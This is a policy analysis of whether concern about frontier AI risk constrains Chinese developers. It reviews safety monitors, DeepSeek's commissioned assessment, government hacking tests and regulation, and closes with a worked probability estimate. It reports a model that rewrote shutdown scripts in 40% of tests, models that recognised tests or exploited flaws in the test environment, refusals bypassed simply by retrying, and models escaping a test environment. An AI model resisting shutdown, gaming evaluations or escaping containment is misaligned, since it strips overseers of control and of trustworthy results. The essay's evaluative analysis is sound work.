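| DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), MiniMax | China | Rose, then fell, in cyber offence, biology and chemistry |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | China | Rose steeply in biology |
| GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) | United States | Stayed low in all four domains |
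| Grok (xAI) | United States | Rose sharply in loss of control |

The falls at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax are the best evidence from the monitor that some Chinese developers were taking misuse more seriously. New models are rarely less capable than those they replace, so safeguards probably improved faster than capabilities. But the improvement did not extend to loss of control. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks.

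On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of that year. Its main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This describes the overall trend and doesn't single out Chinese developers.

Refusals are fairly easy to train and check. Making a model honest, or making sure it lets people switch it off, is harder, and customers are less likely to notice the effort. A company that mainly feared a scandal would work on refusals first, but so might a company that feared both kinds of disaster, because it would make faster progress on the easier problem. We therefore can't infer much about a company's motives if its models do better on refusals than on honesty or accepting shutdown.

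Version 2.0 of the monitor followed on 19 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". At 50% a year, the fastest rise in the first report, an index would take about 2.7 years to triple, but less than a year had passed. Either risk had grown much faster than before, or the new version measured it differently, or both.

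Independent evidence points to a real jump in at least one domain. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the hacking abilities of two American models from that April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest advances the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. But the size of the rise in Concordia AI's indices is reliable only if the older models were also run on the new tests. If it is reliable, safeguards fell well behind capability in the first half of 2026, at least in some leading models.

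Concordia AI has no power over developers, so the thresholds on this monitor serve only as warnings, which companies and regulators can ignore.

### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

DeepSeek paid for the most detailed comparison of a Chinese model with its predecessor. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, compares that model with the April version of V4 Pro and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers the monitor's four domains and harmful manipulation. Concordia AI also monitors DeepSeek's models, so having DeepSeek as a client is a potential conflict of interest. To limit it, the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings.

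The new model was substantially safer than its predecessor. It was also less capable of covertly manipulating people, though dangerous abilities rarely decline from one version to the next. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

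The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Guardrails, extra protections around the model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. In tests of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

For an open-weight model, the results without guardrails matter more, and even those may overstate its safety. Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, so it did not measure how the model would behave if someone retrained the weights to remove refusals.

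The assessment probably did not delay the model. If "0813" stands for 13 August, the assessment appeared 15 weeks after that version. DeepSeek may use the results to improve its next model, but the assessment of this one had little effect on the company beyond the fee and some embarrassment.

DeepSeek may also have commissioned the assessment to help it win European customers, without being especially worried about pathogens or loss of control. "Systemic risk" is the term used in the EU's AI Act, and the five areas closely match the risks named in the EU's code of practice for developers. Still, many companies would have avoided an outside test that could produce a figure like the 40%. The assessment is weak evidence that safety concern constrains DeepSeek, but stronger than anything the company had previously published about frontier risks.

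### Hacking ability in the British and American tests

DeepSeek's lower dangerous capabilities would be a sign of caution if the company had deliberately held them back, but they could also reflect a model that is behind in general. One way to tell is to check whether the model is further behind in a dangerous skill than in overall ability, as it would be if DeepSeek had suppressed that skill.

AISI found no such pattern in hacking. On its tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones overall, so their hacking ability was roughly in line with their general ability. The gap had also narrowed since 2025, when the open models AISI tested were six to 10 months behind. These estimates are too rough to reveal slight restraint, and they predate Alibaba's decision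 to remove attack-related data from Qwen4-Max's training. But by mid-2026, any restraint at Z.ai or DeepSeek had not kept their models' hacking ability noticeably behind their general ability.

The joint American and British analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, shortly before the company published the model's weights. Government testers tested whether the model could build working attacks from known software flaws and break into a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to NIST, the American standards agency that published the analysis, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

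K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into their networks.

They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, which gave Moonshot a reason to delay the open release. Webster concludes that Chinese models already pose real risks of cyber misuse.

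The comparison with American models covers only ability, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards. The results don't show how often an ordinary customer could get the same help from OpenAI or Anthropic.

DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by trying again, which costs little. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro was less capable on that network, but its score for a single attempt understates how useful it is when an attacker can afford many.

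These results seem to conflict with Concordia AI's finding that misuse safeguards were improving in early 2026, probably because the tests measure different things. Many refusal tests consist of plainly harmful questions put to a chatbot, while the government testers gave agents long technical tasks, many of which resemble legitimate security work. A developer could improve its model's answers to the questions without making it refuse the tasks.

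### Tests by CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab

Chinese institutions have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's 2025 tests of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai found that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

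CAICT's results are useful because a Chinese state institution has no obvious reason to make Chinese models look dangerous. But CAICT tested no foreign models, so the results can't show whether Chinese developers were less careful than others. The results are best used as a baseline, because repeating the tests on the same companies' current models could show whether the safeguards had improved.

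Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations include foreign models and cover more kinds of risk. The project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the work into four risk domains and seven areas of testing. Besides hacking and biological and chemical risks, the areas include persuasion, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that escapes human control.

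Version 1.5 of the evaluations added 17 more complex hacking scenarios. It found that reasoning models had become significantly better at persuading and manipulating people. It also found that models could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when as little as 1% to 5% of their training data was contaminated. Careless data selection could therefore make a model less trustworthy, and a test limited to the subject of that data might miss the problem.

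In 2025, the lab also helped test seven frontier models on attacks against networks of several computers. The models managed some simple attacks, did much worse in complex networks and never got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant real-world threat. Kimi K3's success the following July doesn't contradict that conclusion, because the simulated network it attacked had no defensive tools.

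The lab found that no model had crossed a red line, which is reassuring about the models. But because no developer has had to choose between stopping and ignoring the rule, the finding doesn't show which they would do.

### Models that recognise a test

Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often recognised when it was being tested, especially in common tests of whether a model resists shutdown or acts against its operators. The 40% figure for rewriting shutdown scripts could therefore be too low if recognising a test makes the model behave better, or too high if the model treats an artificial scenario as a puzzle whose intended solution is to rewrite the script.

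The model also tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment. That can inflate its capability scores, so Concordia AI audited the test records and found few actual shortcuts.

Public tests have a further weakness, because their questions can end up in a model's training data. A developer could also train on them deliberately to raise a model's safety score without making it safer on other questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models, avoids this problem by keeping its questions private. In its tests, a single jailbreak attempt got help with chemical weapons 5.7% of the time from Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A steady fall in these rates for Chinese models on private tests would be more convincing evidence of improved safety than higher safety scores on public tests, although a model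 might still recognise the style of a private test.

### Safeguards that help a company sell

Companies can also benefit commercially from better safeguards. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column published on 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) argued that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue. If companies start to compete on safety, their safety scores will rise whether or not their managers worry about catastrophes.

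Regulation is a less likely cause of the improvement. Zhang Linghan, a professor of AI governance in Beijing, has said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to ChinAI, Zhang said the system depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reporting to the government. Companies that strengthen their safeguards against frontier risks mostly do so by choice.

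The kind of safeguard a developer builds gives some indication of its motive. Customers will pay for an agent that follows their instructions and resists hijacking, but few will pay more for open weights that still refuse to help with a pathogen after someone has tried to retrain them. A developer that spent money on such weights would probably be worried about misuse. For now, the assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is evidence against that motive. Guardrails improved the model's resistance to jailbreaks most in biology, so a downloaded copy without them loses the most protection there.

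## Reading missing signs and reaching a judgement

Most of the strong signs are missing in China, including compute licences, compulsory dangerous-capability tests and models held back for months on safety grounds. How much this counts against the existence of a constraint depends on how likely a constraint would be to have produced those signs by now.

### Six explanations and what each predicts

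| Why the sign might be missing | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Officials are not worried | Even a serious accident changes no rule for Chinese developers |
| They are worried but put development first | Rules tighten once the economy and Chinese AI both look strong |
| They think current models are below the danger line | A jump in capability or a laboratory demonstration brings limits within months |
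| They expect American labs to meet the danger first | Chinese limits follow an American accident and resemble the American response |
| They lack the means to test | Staff and test methods appear, then binding tests |
| They restrain companies through private instructions | Several developers pause at once without a commercial reason, and the story leaks |

Of these explanations, only private instructions would mean that the state is already imposing a major constraint. The others imply that it isn't, but they lead to very different forecasts. Several could be true at once, since the officials who promote AI and those who police it may not agree.

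The idea that officials are simply not worried has some support, but it is hard to reconcile with the warnings that the party and the CAC gave domestic audiences in the autumn. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Sheehan's view that Xi sees AI as a technology that helps a huge number of industries. Sheehan says American AI circles treat each accident as a clue to whether machines will soon match human intelligence, while China's leaders have no such conclusion in mind.

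Worry can also speed up development. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two sources who said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, concluded that China needs its own Mythos.

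The case for "development first" rests on a longer history. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle between control and growth since 2017 that follows China's view of its own technology and economy. But officials don't always put growth first. *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen switched off custom AI agents in July 2026, as new rules on humanlike chatbots took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories. Regulators will therefore let companies lose popular products over a harm they consider urgent, so they presumably see frontier risks as less urgent than emotional dependence on chatbots.

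Officials could believe that today's models have not reached a dangerous level of capability. Shanghai AI Lab found no model that crossed its red lines, and Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's latest V4 Pro could not complete an attack on a live target on its own. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer says Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This explanation will become less convincing if capabilities keep rising and the rules stay the same.

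If China waits for the Americans to meet the danger first, it has to react quickly. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can rely on American work on alignment and security. If Chinese models are six months behind, the CAC has just enough time to write a rule, since it has finished some in three to five months. If they are only two months behind, the weights of a similar Chinese model could be public before the rule exists.

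China already had one such warning in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. It responded with commentary and a passage in a voluntary framework, and Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3. Officials may have considered the accident too small to act on, but their response is some evidence against the idea that they are waiting for a signal from America to impose limits.

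Limited testing capacity explains some missing signs better than others. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support achieves little without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, notes that technical research on frontier safety is a newer field in China than in America. That could well be why China has no compulsory test for loss of control, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of a compulsory hacking test, because CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab already run hacking tests.

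### Webster on open weights

Webster has given the fullest account of why Beijing still allows developers to publish their best models. He starts from a formula Xi used in 2014, which treats development as the foundation of security and security as a precondition of development. The main generative AI regulation also gives the two equal emphasis. Webster therefore doesn't read Xi's praise for open source in July 2026 as a promise to keep models open. He thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance development and security.

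For now, China benefits greatly from open models. They showed that the country was not as far behind as many people had thought, and they may improve foreign developers' opinion of it. They also undercut expensive American services while Washington is restricting China's chip supply.

Webster, however, doubts that open weights add much to the dangers China already faces from dissidents or hackers. He notes that when Anthropic used Mythos to find serious flaws, it also had a team of experts and enormous computing resources.

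The hacking argument is the weakest part of his account, because agents are starting to supply the expertise. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once, which is some evidence of this but doesn't prove that an amateur could break into a Chinese bank. Still, the number of people who need only the model to carry out an attack is probably growing.

Alarmed officials might also stop only the most advanced open releases. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has suggested they could do this after a major incident. An observer who watches only for a general ban could miss such a move, or a milder step such as filtering training data.

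Webster ends by warning that people who expect a ban may be "waiting for Godot". They may expect one because they have a theory of how Chinese leaders view threats, or because they feel that those leaders are coming to think like Western safety advocates. If there was never much reason to expect a ban, its absence is hardly evidence of anything.

His warning is a good reason to give missing signs less weight, but someone who explains them all away can believe in a hidden constraint forever. An analyst can avoid this by writing down in advance what a worried government or company would probably do, and by when.

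### Could the restraint be private?

Chinese officials do give technology companies private instructions. The documented cases since early 2025 show how such instructions usually come to light.

| Private step | How it became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Officials guard DeepSeek's staff and screen its investors, early 2025 | Press reports within months | Wider travel curbs |
| Top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms need approval to travel, from early 2026 | Bloomberg, May 2026 | State Council rules in force on 15 September |
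| Agencies tell some AI and chip executives that their families need approval too | Bloomberg, 28 September 2026 | Officials reportedly plan to extend the list |
| The commerce ministry discusses limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, June 2026 | Reuters, 7 July | Draft export rules on 16 October |

*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the new travel rules allow exit bans on people who may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, says the rules gave the later curbs on families a legal basis. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese-founded startup Manus. In April, the state planner ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion deal.

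The instructions in these four cases became public within about five months, and two of the cases led to published rules. All of the instructions were meant to keep technology and people in China. No comparable leak describes officials telling a developer to delay a model because it could escape control or help someone make a pathogen.

The sample of leaked instructions is biased because it excludes those that never leaked. Travel curbs are also more likely to leak because they affect many people and their families, whereas a phone call about one model might reach only a dozen people. But a policy of restraining several developers would involve many such calls. If each call independently had a 50% chance of leaking within six months (an invented figure), the chance that three calls all stayed secret for that long would be one in eight.

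A company's own explanation would be little help in detecting a private order. Doubao told users that it was switching off its agents, citing necessary product adjustments, but the shutdown date was the day the new rules took effect. If the rules had not been published, outsiders would probably have taken the change for an ordinary business decision. A developer privately ordered to hold back a model could be just as vague.

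The effects of an order are harder to hide than the order itself. Rivals and customers would notice if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all stopped releasing models in the same month. But in the second half of 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all released stronger models, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Officials may have privately shaped one release, perhaps by asking for a few days' delay or better safeguards, but a hidden major constraint on the whole industry is much less likely.

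Some discussion of limits has been public. In May 2026, legal experts at a roundtable on open-source AI proposed three tiers of control, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Basic tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or would have to restrict them to domestic use. The Straits Times mentioned the proposal as a hint of what export restrictions might look like, and the domestic-use option suggests a concern with foreign access. A ban on all public release would also be a constraint within China.

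### The same signs in the United States

If a sign is missing in both China and the United States, its absence doesn't show that China is unusually relaxed. American developers say a great deal about catastrophic risk, and the US government has intervened against specific models, so the comparison also shows which signs concern about AI safety tends to produce.

| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
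| Licence tied to training compute | None | None |
| Compulsory dangerous-capability tests | None in published federal rules | None |
| State action against a particular model | Yes, in June 2026 | None known |
| Model withheld by its developer | Mythos, for months | Weights of GLM-5.3, for about two weeks |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Yes, in some states | None |

China is not alone in putting AI development first. Before June 2026, the US federal government relied on voluntary tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models to a Commerce Department centre for testing before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes. In May, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order on frontier AI hours before he was due to sign it. According to Just Security, an online legal journal, the concern was that the order could slow American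 companies in their race with China.

The order Trump signed on 2 June said that its section on frontier models did not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationalities at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

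A report that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities reportedly prompted the letter. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable was unavailable to the public for about 19 days.

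OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners, and Axios reported on 8 July that officials had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, despite the order's wording. OpenAI's 12-day delay was about as long as Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

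The American motive is also open to doubt. The letter applied to foreigners, which suggests a fear of losing technology if we judge it by the standard used for China's export draft. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and that it was hard to tell whether the administration was concerned about safety or trying to hurt a company it disliked. The reported trigger and the added safeguards make safety the more likely motive, but not the only one.

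State laws are more predictable. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws requires a model to pass a test. Chinese developers have no equivalent duty to publish the thresholds at which they would stop.

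On 11 June, America had no binding federal tests or licences, but the government intervened the next day using an old export law. The absence of compulsory tests was therefore a poor guide to what officials would do. Chinese officials have comparable freedom to improvise.

But America also had signs that China lacks. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months at its own expense, and the Commerce Department's order became public within a day. A similar Chinese order might stay secret for longer. Lawfare, an American legal publication, notes that courts, journalists and civil society play a much larger part in American AI policy than in China's. However, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October, four months after Trump's order, the American government had still not published the framework for testing frontier models.

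The comparison is more favorable to China after accounting for timing. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026. If Chinese models are about six months behind, their developers would have faced the same decision from about October. Two months of silence since then is weak evidence of indifference, but another year of silence would be much stronger evidence.

### A worked estimate

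The calculation below shows how a reader could combine the evidence on whether at least one leading Chinese developer is now under a major constraint because of concern about frontier risks. The starting point and the ratios are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

Suppose that the reader starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

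- The delay to GLM-5.3 gets a ratio of 2. That is generous, because a minor constraint is only indirect evidence for a major one.
- The export draft gets only 1.1, because it leaves developers free to release any model in China. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster also explained that the draft would restrict models trained on "important data" whatever their size, as *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported. That has more to do with secrets than with danger.
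- The absence of binding dangerous-capability tests gets 0.6, because a country with a major constraint would be more likely to have them.

0.25 × 2 × 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.33

Odds of 0.33 are a probability of 0.33/1.33, or about 25%. The good news from Z.ai and the missing tests have almost cancelled out. If the ratio for GLM-5.3 were 1.5 instead of 2, the result would be about 20%, the reader's starting probability.

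The ratio of 0.6 for the missing tests is the most debatable figure. Suppose that without a major constraint, China would have no such tests in 95 of 100 cases. A ratio of 0.6 then means that with a major constraint, it would have none in 57 cases and would have introduced them in the other 43. That 43 may be too high for a government that has taken frontier risks seriously only recently. If it would have introduced tests in only 10 of 100 cases, the ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95.

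0.25 × 2 × 1.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52

The estimate is now about 34%. The American record supports this reading, because the United States has restricted particular models even though it, too, has no compulsory federal tests. The speed of the companion-chatbot rule supports the other reading, which gives an estimate only nine points lower. On either reading, a major constraint is less likely than not.

Signs that share a cause should not be counted as separate evidence. ByteDance's new department, Alibaba's removal of attack-related data, the CAC's warning and the third version of TC260's framework all came after the spring's jump in hacking ability. Giving each its own ratio of 1.5 would raise the 25% to about 63%. If all four were reactions to that jump, it would be fairer to apply 1.5 once to the whole group, which gives 33%. Even that may be too high, since GLM-5.3's delay was partly a reaction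 to the same jump.

Missing signs can share a cause too. If China has few people who can test for loss of control, that shortage alone could explain the absence of a binding test, published thresholds and a model that failed. Giving each of the three a ratio of 0.6 would lower the estimate to about 11%, which is as misleading as the 63%. An analyst can avoid both mistakes by asking how surprising each new fact is to someone who already knows the others.

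### What to watch in 2027

The explanation that it is still too early for binding tests will become weaker with time. If China still has none by the end of September 2027, and its models have kept improving, a ratio of 0.4 for the missing tests would be reasonable. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the estimate to about 18%.

A compute licence would strengthen the case that safety concern is constraining frontier development, but it may not be the best sign to wait for. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and GLM-5.3's hacking ability jumped without a new base model.

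The talks with the United States could produce evidence that is hard to get otherwise. Sheehan argues that dialogue often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards, even if neither side trusts the other's promises. A detailed Chinese account of how officials test for a dangerous ability would raise the estimate a little, but general statements about taking the risk seriously would not change it.

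The dates below are deadlines for checking, chosen from companies' plans and the timing of earlier rules and events.

| Check by | What to look at | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | GLM-5.4 and Z.ai's planned flagship of about 3 trillion parameters | Z.ai publishes dangerous-capability results and keeps weights closed because of them | Z.ai publishes the weights within days of launch and no test results |
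| 30 April 2027 | The final export catalogue, if it takes about six months like the last revision | Officials can refuse an open release because of hacking or biological risks | Open releases still get licences automatically |
| 31 July 2027 | Company announcements at the World AI Conference | A leading developer publishes a measurable red line and names who can stop a launch | Companies sign another pledge without thresholds |
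| 30 September 2027 | TC260's next framework and its content-testing standard | Dangerous capabilities get their own pass marks at registration | TC260 issues a fourth voluntary framework and no binding test follows |
| 31 October 2027 | ByteDance's alignment department, a year after its launch | Staff or outside testers describe a launch that it delayed | ByteDance releases stronger agents and publishes no safety framework |
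| Six months after any major AI accident | Rules for Chinese developers | Officials limit what developers may release to Chinese users | Officials restrict only foreign access, or issue only statements |
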